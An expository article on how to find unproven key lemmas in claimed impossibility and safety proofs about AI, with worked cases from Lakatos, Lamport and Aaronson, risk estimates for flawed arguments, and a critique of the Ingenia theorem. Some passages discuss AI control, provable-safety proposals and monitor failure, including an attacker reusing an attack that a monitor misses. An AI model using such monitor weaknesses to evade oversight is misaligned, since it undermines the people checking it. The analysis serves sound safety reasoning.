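# Unproven key lemmas in claimed impossibility and safety proofs about AI

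## What an impossibility or safety proof claims, and where it can fail

An impossibility proof about AI is a mathematical argument that no system of a stated kind can do a stated thing, for example that no program can check every other program for safety, or that no language model can always answer correctly. A safety proof is an argument that a system of a stated kind will avoid a stated harm, always or with a stated probability. Researchers regularly publish both kinds, and the argument often depends on one step that the author assumed, misread or never checked.

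A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, and its hypotheses are the conditions under which it holds. A proof is a series of statements leading from the hypotheses to the conclusion. Each statement must be a hypothesis, an earlier theorem, or a logical consequence of the statements before it. A lemma is a smaller result proved along the way, and a key lemma is one without which the conclusion does not follow. A gap is a step in the proof that has not been justified.

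A simple impossibility result is that no lossless compression program can shorten every file. The hypothesis is that the program is lossless, meaning that a decompressor can always recover the original file. The lemma is that there are $2^n$ files exactly $n$ bits long, but only $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ shorter files. A program that shortened every $n$-bit file would therefore have to compress two of them to the same file, and the decompressor could not recover both.

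A simple safety guarantee can be given for a controller that reads a room's temperature once a minute and switches the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 25 degrees or more. The guarantee assumes that the thermometer is accurate, that the heater warms the room by at most one degree a minute, that the room never warms while the heater is off, and that the room starts below 26 degrees. Under these assumptions, the room never reaches 26 degrees. Any minute with the heater on starts below 25 and so stays below 26, and the temperature doesn't rise during a minute with the heater off.

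An impossibility result covers every system in a class, including systems nobody has thought of yet, so one working counterexample refutes it. A safety guarantee covers one system or design in every situation its hypotheses allow, and is false if the system behaves unsafely even once under those hypotheses.

Impossibility claims about AI vary widely in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected the ones they thought relevant and sorted them by the cause of the obstacle. Some come from the limits of deduction, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop. Some come from induction, where finite data fit many models, or from indistinguishability, where different causes produce the same data and collecting more does not help. Tradeoff results, like Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, show that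 several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Intractability results concern problems that a computer could solve in principle, but not with the time or memory available.

The survey's main table has 44 named entries and a column for whether each is proven. Eight are marked "no", at least in part, including Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Five more are marked "not rigorous". Three of those five are theorems that the survey itself introduces, and another is Yampolskiy's own result, the "uncontrollability of AI", whose proof is listed as working under "degenerate conditions".

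More recent papers often claim more. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents limits meant to hold for any AI system, including a superintelligent one, that has information to protect from extraction through prompts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and tractably. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five separate proofs that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, rests on a contradiction. Another claimed proof concludes that no feasible method can learn human-level AI from data.

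### Reductions, worst cases and conditions

Many of these proofs work by reduction. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve problem B could also solve problem A, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, if a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete a file, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops. We would write a new program that simulates P without deleting any real files, then deletes a file if the simulation ends. The checker would report that the new program deletes a file exactly when P stops. Turing proved that no method can determine whether P stops for every P, so no such checker exists.

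Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, builds a set of theorems on this pattern and is unusually open about the key lemma, stating Turing's result briefly and remarking that everything that follows depends on it. Authors can get the direction of a reduction backwards. Rewriting your own problem as a famously hard one doesn't prove that yours is hard, because you can rewrite easy problems that way too.

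The checker theorem is also a worst-case result. It concerns the hardest programs in the class and may have no bearing on a particular program you want to check. The compression theorem likewise shows that some file will not shrink, even though ordinary text shrinks very well. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) are compatible because the first is about whether a language model must give false answers somewhere, and the second is about how often it must. *Hallucination is Inevitable* lists among its limitations that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which are the ones most users would like explained. Pérez-Acle also calls the rulebook theorems worst-case statements, and reports simulations in which randomly generated programs rarely run into the obstacle.

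A conditional theorem proves that its conclusion holds if a stated, unproven assumption is true. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. It is a theorem that the program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, because then no such number exists. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody has proved the program safe, though someone confident in the conjecture might reasonably let it run.

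### Four places for a gap

The mathematics may be sound and the gap may lie in the interpretation step, which equates the formal statement with the headline claim about real AI. For example, a proof might conclude that a household robot never strikes anyone because the formal model defines a strike as contact with the gripper at more than one metre per second, and the controller caps the gripper at half that speed. Every step is correct, but the robot could still knock someone down the stairs with its elbow, which the definition doesn't cover.

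There is a real argument of about the same size in Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. Take an AI under "explicit control", meaning that it follows orders more or less literally, and give it the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed; if it disobeys, it has again failed to follow the order. So no AI obeys every possible order. Fine, but the paper's conclusion is that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and to get there a reader must accept that stumbling over a self-contradictory order is the loss of control people worry about. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the same proof would make any sufficiently complex agent uncontrollable, humans included, and would rule out self-control as well. (The 2022 paper has other arguments for looser kinds of control, but they are much less formal.)

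Press coverage can stretch the interpretation of a proof further. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims that language models cannot carry out or verify tasks beyond a certain complexity. Landymore's Futurism article on the paper omits that qualifier from its headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, but includes it in the text and notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

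A hypothesis can also fail. If the heater is in a room with a large south-facing window, the room warms on a sunny day even with the heater off, and it may well pass 26 degrees. One of the theorem's conditions does not hold in this room, although the proof has no error and the words mean what they seem to mean. Whoever relied on the theorem when installing the controller assumed that condition without checking it. Brcic and Yampolskiy raise the more general worry in their survey that people do not know the axioms of the physical world. This is one of their reasons for thinking that nobody will ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, though they consider probabilistic guarantees attainable.

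A proof can also contain an invalid inference. Suppose component A never sends anything over the network, and component B never opens the password file. Neither can leak the password alone, so a proof might conclude that a system made of A and B cannot leak it either. This doesn't follow, because A can read the password and pass it to B, which sends it out. The proof is missing a lemma that A and B cannot communicate.

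A common mistake in impossibility proofs is to swap the order of "for every" and "there is". If for every detector there is a program it misjudges, it does not follow that every detector misjudges the same program, because someone could build a detector with the correct verdict on that program hard-coded.

Finally, a proof may rely on a cited result that is false or says something else. For example, a hypothetical proof might argue that planning the shortest delivery round is the travelling salesman problem, that complexity theorists have proved nobody can solve this problem, and that therefore no AI can plan the shortest round. Complexity theorists actually proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts believe have none. This result concerns the worst case, and it implies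 that a fast method is impossible only if those experts are right. Software has found provably shortest rounds through tens of thousands of points.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, argues that every useful network flexible enough to imitate any continuous function must be catastrophically unstable almost everywhere. The argument relies heavily on "Whitney's theorem", which Yao takes to say that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. The reference list has no entry for Whitney, and Hassler Whitney's best-known theorem on the subject, from 1955, is nearly the opposite. It shows that a typical smooth map of the plane into itself folds along curves, has cusps at isolated points, and is regular everywhere else. The paper's central theorem and the many corollaries that cite it depend on the Whitney step, though Yao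 also makes a separate argument about networks with piecewise-linear units that does not.

### Unproved is not the same as false

Refuting a proof removes a reason for believing its conclusion, but does not show that the conclusion is false. For example, the argument "seven is prime, all primes are odd, therefore seven is odd" fails because two is an even prime, yet seven is still odd. Similarly, if a proof that nobody can control superintelligent AI has a gap, it does not follow that somebody can, and a gap in a safety proof does not show that the system is dangerous.

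Refuting a conclusion takes different work, which for an impossibility claim usually means producing a system that does the supposedly impossible thing. For a safety guarantee, it means producing a run in which the harm occurs even though the hypotheses hold. The leaky pair of components refutes its miniature theorem in this way, but the sunny window doesn't refute the heater theorem, because that theorem never applied to that room.

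Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, noticed that people use "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that there is a mathematical proof from specified axioms, and sometimes only that they can't see any way to do the thing. If an impossibility proof fails and nobody can repair it, its conclusion is "impossible" only in the second sense. How much weight that deserves is debatable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is hard.

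Yampolskiy would put the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. He says that computer scientists normally show that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest resources in it, and that he found no proof that AI control is solvable even in principle. He is right that the optimists have no theorem either, but research seems less orderly than he describes. Programmers had fast tests for prime numbers in the 1970s, with a very small chance of error, but nobody proved until 2002 that a fast test with no element of chance exists.

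### What people do with these proofs

An impossibility proof can be used to argue for abandoning a line of research. Yao lists approaches that the corollaries supposedly rule out, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and safety through debate between AI systems. In the paper's own worked example, which has two-dimensional inputs, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters. Even a network with a single neuron would then count as unsafe, which is a good reason to recheck the proof before giving up on interpretability research.

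Impossibility proofs are also used to argue for stopping a technology. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt cited Yampolskiy's 2022 paper for the statement that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, and called for a global pause in frontier AI development. The paper makes the narrower claim that nobody can have complete control and safety together with 100% certainty. To get from "no perfect solution" to "no solution", Hunt adds the premise that a superintelligence will exploit any hole, however tiny, so probabilistic solutions are no use. Hunt states this premise openly, and it might be true, but the article doesn't prove it. Yampolskiy himself told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1 percent to perhaps 2. There may be good grounds for a pause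 that don't depend on this theorem.

Safety proofs are meant to justify trust. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their safety specification. Computers can check such proofs with little computation, as proof assistants (programs that verify every step of a formal proof) already do for mathematics. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so Tegmark and Omohundro write that humanity can trust machines protected by such proofs. They admit that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a rule that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They think this rule is quite easy to write down formally, and it probably is, but a thief with a stolen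 password has valid credentials and would get in without violating the theorem.

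## How to find the step on which the conclusion depends

Authors often leave the key lemma unstated, so a reader has to look for it. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Imre Lakatos (1963) showed how counterexamples can help, using a dialogue in an imaginary classroom about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

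The teacher gives a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines the polyhedron as a hollow rubber shell, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. Because one face is gone, the teacher now needs to show that V − E + F = 1. The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The teacher then removes the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last remaining triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

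The pupils doubt all three steps. One of them removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube, which takes away a face but no edges or corners. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a lemma while Euler's formula still holds for the cube. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4 instead of 2, and a picture frame gives 0. The hollow cube is also a local counterexample, since its surface can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out.

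A pupil called Delta defends the formula by saying that these solids are not real polyhedra, and he narrows the definition of a polyhedron each time a new counterexample turns up. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Another pupil mockingly suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula.

Some counterexamples are global but not local, meaning that the conclusion is false although every stated premise is true. The proof then needs another lemma that nobody wrote down. Gregory Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, illustrates this with another of Cauchy's proofs. Cauchy claimed that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps). Niels Henrik Abel noticed that the series $\sin x - \frac{1}{2}\sin 2x + \frac{1}{3}\sin 3x - \dots$ is an exception.

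A simpler exception is the sequence $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ for x from 0 to 1. Every function in it is continuous, but the limit is 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. The closer x is to 1, the more slowly its powers approach 0. At x = 0.9 the 44th power is the first below 0.01, at x = 0.99 it is the 459th, and no single power is below 0.01 for every x below 1.

Abel restricted such theorems to functions that have a power series. This was safe, but it excluded many functions for which Cauchy's theorem is true. Philipp Seidel instead examined the proof and found the hidden lemma. Cauchy needed a single number of steps that works for every x, but he had assumed only that each x has some number of steps that works. The stronger condition is now called uniform convergence, and the theorem is correct if it is added.

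Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes Lakatos's summary of the method: find the "guilty lemma" that a counterexample refutes, make it explicit, and build it into the theorem as a condition. Corfield thinks this poorly describes how mathematics generally develops, and he may well be right. But someone checking a claimed proof needs only the part about finding the lemma, which is useful either way.

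### Tests to run on a proof

You usually don't have a counterexample when you start reading, but there are several ways to look for the unproven lemma that the conclusion depends on. Most of them don't require you to be able to write the proof yourself.

One way to find the step is to list everything the conclusion depends on, including definitions and cited theorems, then cross out one item at a time and check whether the conclusion could now be false. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2011), works through a short proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that is good practice for this. The theorem is that if a function has a positive slope at every point of an interval, the function increases across the interval. Without the word "interval", the theorem fails for −1/x, which is defined everywhere except at zero. Its slope is always positive,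 but its value drops from 1 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 1. The proof must therefore use the assumption that the domain is an interval. The step that uses it, which is so small that Lamport wonders whether to mention it, is that an interval contains every point between any two of its points.

If the proof still works after you cross out a hypothesis, the author may just have been cautious. It's more worrying if that hypothesis was supposed to make the problem hard.

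A proof written in Lamport's style already contains the list. Each step has a number and a reason that names the facts it uses, and the last step must be the statement to be proved. The writer adds smaller numbered steps beneath any step a reader might doubt. When Lamport rewrote Spivak's four-sentence proof this way, he noticed that Spivak had never explained why the argument, which concerns two chosen points, proves the theorem. Lamport also recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, an earlier article, he recalls adopting the method after losing track of what he had and hadn't proved. The method has not caught on widely. In his note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport writes that twenty years later he found mathematicians polite about it but still not ready to try it.

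The next task is to follow each symbol and each quantifier (a phrase like "for every" or "there is") from the introduction to the appendix, checking that its meaning stays the same. For example, a paper's introduction may claim that a monitor catches every attack with probability at least 0.99, while the appendix proves that it catches 99% of attacks drawn at random from a test set, with the letter p used for both. But an attacker who finds one attack in the other 1% can reuse it, and the monitor may miss it every time. Assumptions need the same check, because, as Lamport complains, it is hard to tell how long an assumption stays in force in a prose proof. "Suppose the attacker cannot see the monitor's settings" in Lemma 2 may or may not still apply in Theorem 5.

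Another test is to replace the system in an impossibility proof with one for which you know the task is possible. If every step still applies, the proof is wrong. For example, someone might argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, because it can receive infinitely many inputs and nobody can test them all. The same argument applies to a one-line program that ignores its input and prints "hello". It can also receive infinitely many inputs, but you can see what it does by reading the line. The argument's unstated lemma is that testing is the only way to verify a program. For a safety proof, you would substitute a system you know is dangerous.

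*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a 2008 blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, gives a standard example. The problem 3SAT asks whether a row of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition specifies positions for three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its specified position. Someone might try to prove that this takes exponential time by arguing that n switches have $2^n$ settings and that each takes some time to rule out. The argument fails because it applies equally to 2SAT, where each condition names two switches, and computers can solve 2SAT quickly. A commenter on the post remembered an author who answered this objection by saying that his lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. He was assuming that 3SAT doesn't have one, which was what he had set out to prove.

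Vinay Deolalikar's claimed 2010 proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, failed partly for a similar reason. Deolalikar relied on the structure of the set of solutions. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), Aaronson wrote that this structure cannot by itself separate problems like 3SAT from much easier ones. Substituting ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into the claimed proof that no feasible method can learn human-level AI is a test of the same kind.

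Trivial and extreme cases are quick to try. Spivak's proof begins by choosing two different points in the interval, but by the book's own definition an interval can be empty or contain a single point. The theorem still holds in those cases, because a function can't decrease without two points to compare. *How to write a 21st Century Proof* (2015), a blog summary, quotes Lamport's warning that forgetting to require a nonempty set is trivial in a theorem but can be a serious bug in an algorithm. Suppose a self-driving car discards every plan that fails a safety check and carries out the best of the rest. The claim that it only carries out plans that pass depends on there always being at least one. If none pass, the software still has to do something, and even stopping is unsafe in the fast lane.

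It also helps to put ordinary numbers into a bound. For example, a theorem might guarantee that a system fails with probability at most $50/\sqrt{n}$ after n successful test runs. With 1,000 runs, the bound is about 1.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative until n is above 2,500.

When a proof cites a theorem, a reader can look up the theorem and compare its hypotheses with what the proof has established. Spivak's proof cites the Mean Value Theorem, by which a function's slope somewhere between two points equals its average slope between them. The theorem requires the function to be continuous from one point to the other, endpoints included, and to have a slope everywhere between them. Lamport's curious child asks why the function is continuous. The answer is another theorem, 36 pages earlier in the book, which the proof doesn't mention.

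A proof about neural networks may cite the Mean Value Theorem where it doesn't apply. The ReLU, a common unit in these networks, outputs 0 for a negative input and outputs a positive input unchanged. Between −1 and 1 its average slope is one half, but its actual slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and it has no slope at zero. Any step that relied on the theorem here needs a different justification.

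Once you have found the lemma, you can restate the result as a conditional theorem. The argument about infinitely many inputs becomes "if testing is the only way to verify a program, nobody can verify an AI system", and readers can see which premise to dispute. In *Yet more errors in papers*, Aaronson did this to his own 2006 theorem. He had claimed that if a quantum computer could solve a certain class of hard problems with the help of a suitable quantum state, a hierarchy of harder classes would collapse. He later realised that he could prove this only under the stronger assumption that a string of ordinary bits would be enough help.

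A condition can also be so strong that it assumes the conclusion, as in "The system is safe provided that it never does anything unsafe." In Lakatos's dialogue, after the teacher has patched the proof several times, a pupil agrees that if you remove the triangles without changing V − E + F, then V − E + F does not change.

### Signs that a proof is wrong

These tests take time, and there are more claimed proofs than anyone can read. Aaronson wrote his ten signs to help readers decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He was responding to a preprint that claimed a fast method for telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Three commenters on his blog thought it looked good, and then the author withdrew the claim. Someone later argued that the approach, if sound, would have implied P = NP, which few experts believe.

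Aaronson is suspicious if a paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics, or if it spends pages on textbook material or the deep philosophical implications of its result. Other signs are quick versions of the tests above. The argument may prove something much stronger that is false, or conflict with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention. The abstract may say "we show" where the conclusion says "seems to work". The sign he finds hardest to apply, though it is often decisive, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told that you are in Beijing, when any pagoda roofs you see are probably in Chinatown.

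Aaronson says that a paper can fail some of these tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong. A commenter objected that the 2002 paper on testing for prime numbers, which is correct, shows three of the signs. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a new idea in it and a reason nobody had thought of it earlier. So two well-informed people can apply the list to the same paper and get different answers. The list is a decent way to choose what to read, but you still have to find the error. I also expect the sign about philosophical implications to work badly for papers on AI, where the implications are usually the reason for writing.

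### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose you have run every test and found nothing. The proof could still be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this possibility affects a claimed risk. A safety report that gives the probability of a catastrophe actually gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

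$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{argument sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{argument flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Say a report claims a risk of one in a billion, or $10^{-9}$. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a hundred. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}.$$

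This is ten thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion, or even replacing it with a proof that the harm was impossible, would still leave the answer at about $10^{-5}$.

The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is the number we know least about. Ord and colleagues set it at one in a thousand in their example and get a result of just over one in a million, but they admit that we have very little idea what it should be for a real case, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). There is at least some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Based on retraction rates in medical journals, they consider one in a thousand a rather optimistic estimate of that chance.

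Long arguments have more steps that could contain an error. Before the RHIC particle collider started running in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the claimed risk.

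The physicists' argument had a gap. They had argued that high-energy collisions happen naturally all over the universe, and that the Earth is still here. But even if such collisions did destroy planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone doesn't show that the collisions are safe. Max Tegmark (later a co-author of *Provably safe systems*) and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

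According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited a probability below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be right if the argument behind it is sound, but nobody is that sure that an argument is sound.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no proof that even dropping a pencil is harmless can be entirely certain. Ord and colleagues reply that when an action has no plausible way to destroy the world, not doing it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but helps less with a new technology, where people disagree about what is plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues separately that the objection has little force for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people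 claim are far from tiny.

The formula also applies to claimed proofs that AI will certainly cause a disaster. The chance of a flaw in such a proof makes the disaster less likely than claimed.

### Two safety checks

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for having three arguments, all of which would have to fail for its conclusion to be wrong. The first is that black holes should evaporate at once. The second is that if they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which seems unlikely. The third is that even if they lasted and shed their charge, any that grew fast would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

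A second argument helps less the more often it fails together with the first, and the same is true of safety checks on an AI system. If two checks each miss 1% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of failures, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose the misses are slightly correlated, perhaps because the same company trained both checks on similar examples. If each check misses with probability p and the correlation between misses is ρ, the probability that both miss is

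$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, nearly eleven times the earlier figure. When the first check misses a failure, the second now misses it about 11% of the time instead of 1%. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the joint miss rate.

Independence is therefore the key lemma of the claim that the two checks miss only one failure in 10,000. It's easy to overlook because the proof assumes it simply by multiplying the two miss rates. It's also hard to test, because finding no joint misses in 1,000 known failures is weak evidence of independence. If the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.1, you should expect about one joint miss in that sample, and about a third of the time you'll see none.

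### Where the tests fall short

These tests can miss a subtle error of inference. In Lakatos's dialogue, the teacher answers the jigsaw objection by restricting the removal of triangles to the boundary of the flat network. The repair works for the tetrahedron, the simplest polyhedron, and for the cube if you remove the triangles in a sensible order, so it looks complete. But a pupil finds an order in which removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles also removes two edges but no corner, which leaves two separate triangles and changes the total. Nothing in the tests would lead you to try that order. Lakatos thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and sometimes decades.

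Experts also miss errors in their own work. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson describes four substantive mistakes in his published papers that students and colleagues later pointed out. None of them affected a paper's main message, so an error you find may not be in the key lemma.

These tests can also be misused to dismiss a sound theorem. Every interesting theorem has assumptions, and removing a necessary one will always break it. That shows where the theorem applies, but you still have to check whether the assumption is true in the case you care about. For example, the theorem that no program can shorten every file assumes lossless compression, so it doesn't cover programs that shrink photos by discarding detail. It does refute a company's claim to have a lossless program that shortens every file, because that claim makes the same assumption.

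## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-level AI by training it on records of what people do. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer. They accept that such an AI is possible in principle, but conclude that finding one would take an astronomical amount of time or data. Anything companies build in the next few decades, they argue, will therefore be at best a "decoy" that only superficially resembles a human mind.

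The paper passed peer review at the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning, and quoted van Rooij calling it "impossible".

Most of the proof is fine. The trouble is that one letter, $\mathcal{D}$, has two meanings.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI to behave like people. Ingenia can draw examples at will, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person exists. If the task is infeasible even under these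 conditions, the argument goes, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who mostly work with text scraped from the internet.

The authors call the formal version of this task AI-by-Learning. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and each behaviour is a string of $m$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might display in situation $s$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution that the examples come from. Ingenia also receives a number $K$, the greatest length the finished program may have. The task is to find a program no longer than $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, satisfies

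$$p(A) \ge g + \varepsilon(n).$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability that $A$ produces a human-like behaviour (one in $B_s$) in a situation $s$ drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Blind guessing would score $g$, the number of behaviours in $B_s$ divided by the number in $B$. The formula makes sense only if $g$ is the same in every situation. $A$ must beat guessing by a margin of $\varepsilon(n)$. Training may go badly if Ingenia draws unhelpful examples, and $\delta(n)$ is how often it has to go well.

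Both $\delta(n)$ and $\varepsilon(n)$ can be very small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed number $d$ they are at least $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough.

For example, suppose that each situation is 10,000 bits long, about one or two paragraphs of text, and that 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like. Guessing then scores 25%. If $\delta(n)$ and $\varepsilon(n)$ are both $1/n$, the AI needs to score only 25.01%, and Ingenia's method needs to produce such an AI only once in 10,000 attempts. The authors chose this weak requirement on purpose, because a proof that nobody can feasibly meet it would also rule out meeting a stricter one.

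The proof also places few restrictions on the programs. Ingenia can use any programming language that can at least express simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices. The proof assumes that every candidate program runs fast, so any difficulty lies in finding the right program rather than in running it.

### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, and it goes in the right direction because a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem known to be hard.

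The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the authors take from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara. You can draw random examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. You also have a number $k$ and a promise that one of these is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ correctly every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most $k$, however slow, is correct with probability above $\frac{1}{2} + 1/2^{n^{1-\gamma}}$.

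Here $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. (The paper's symbol for it is $\delta$, but it is unrelated to $\delta(n)$ above.) If $\gamma$ is one half and $n$ is 10,000, no program can beat a coin toss in the chance case by more than $1/2^{100}$, which is less than one part in $10^{30}$.

You have to determine which case you are in. The cases are far apart, but the obvious way to recognise the perfect case is to find the perfect program among about $2^k$ candidates. According to van Rooij and colleagues, Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard. Another NP-hard problem, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring territories match.

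Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method $M$ for AI-by-Learning. The authors use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and its $y$ as the one human-like response. There are only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%. Set $K$ equal to $k$.
2. Run $M$ on examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples and record its score.
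4. Repeat this many times and keep the best score. If it beats 50% by a non-negligible margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

With $n = 10{,}000$ again, and $\delta(n)$ and $\varepsilon(n)$ both equal to $1/n$, each run of $M$ in the perfect case has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a program that scores 50.01% or more, because a good program exists. The probability that 50,000 runs all fail is below 1%. Ten billion test examples per program are more than enough to distinguish 50.01% from 50%. In the chance case, no program that short can do noticeably better than 50%, so $M$ can't return one that does.

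These numbers are big, but they are only $5n$ and $100n^2$. Complexity theorists call a procedure fast, or tractable, if its running time grows like a power of $n$ rather than exponentially. The whole procedure is therefore a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no such solution exists, $M$ cannot exist either.

The Ingenia theorem depends on the assumption that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even one that draws random samples and occasionally gives a wrong answer. The assumption has to cover such methods because the procedure in the proof works this way. Most experts believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem is conditional.

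### Two distributions with one name

The gap is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that $\mathcal{D}$ describes human behaviour when Ingenia's problem is introduced, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from examples of what people do, but step 2 gives it bit strings that may come from a hidden program no person has ever carried out, and assumes it will learn from those as well.

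If it doesn't, there is no contradiction. $M$ might learn to imitate people very well and still return a useless program for these strange bits. The procedure would then answer "chance" in a perfect case, and Perfect-vs-Chance would remain unsolved.

The proof shows, under the usual complexity assumptions, that no fast method works for every $\mathcal{D}$. This doesn't imply the headline claim, that no fast method works for the particular $\mathcal{D}$ that describes people, because a fast method could work for that $\mathcal{D}$ and fail for others.

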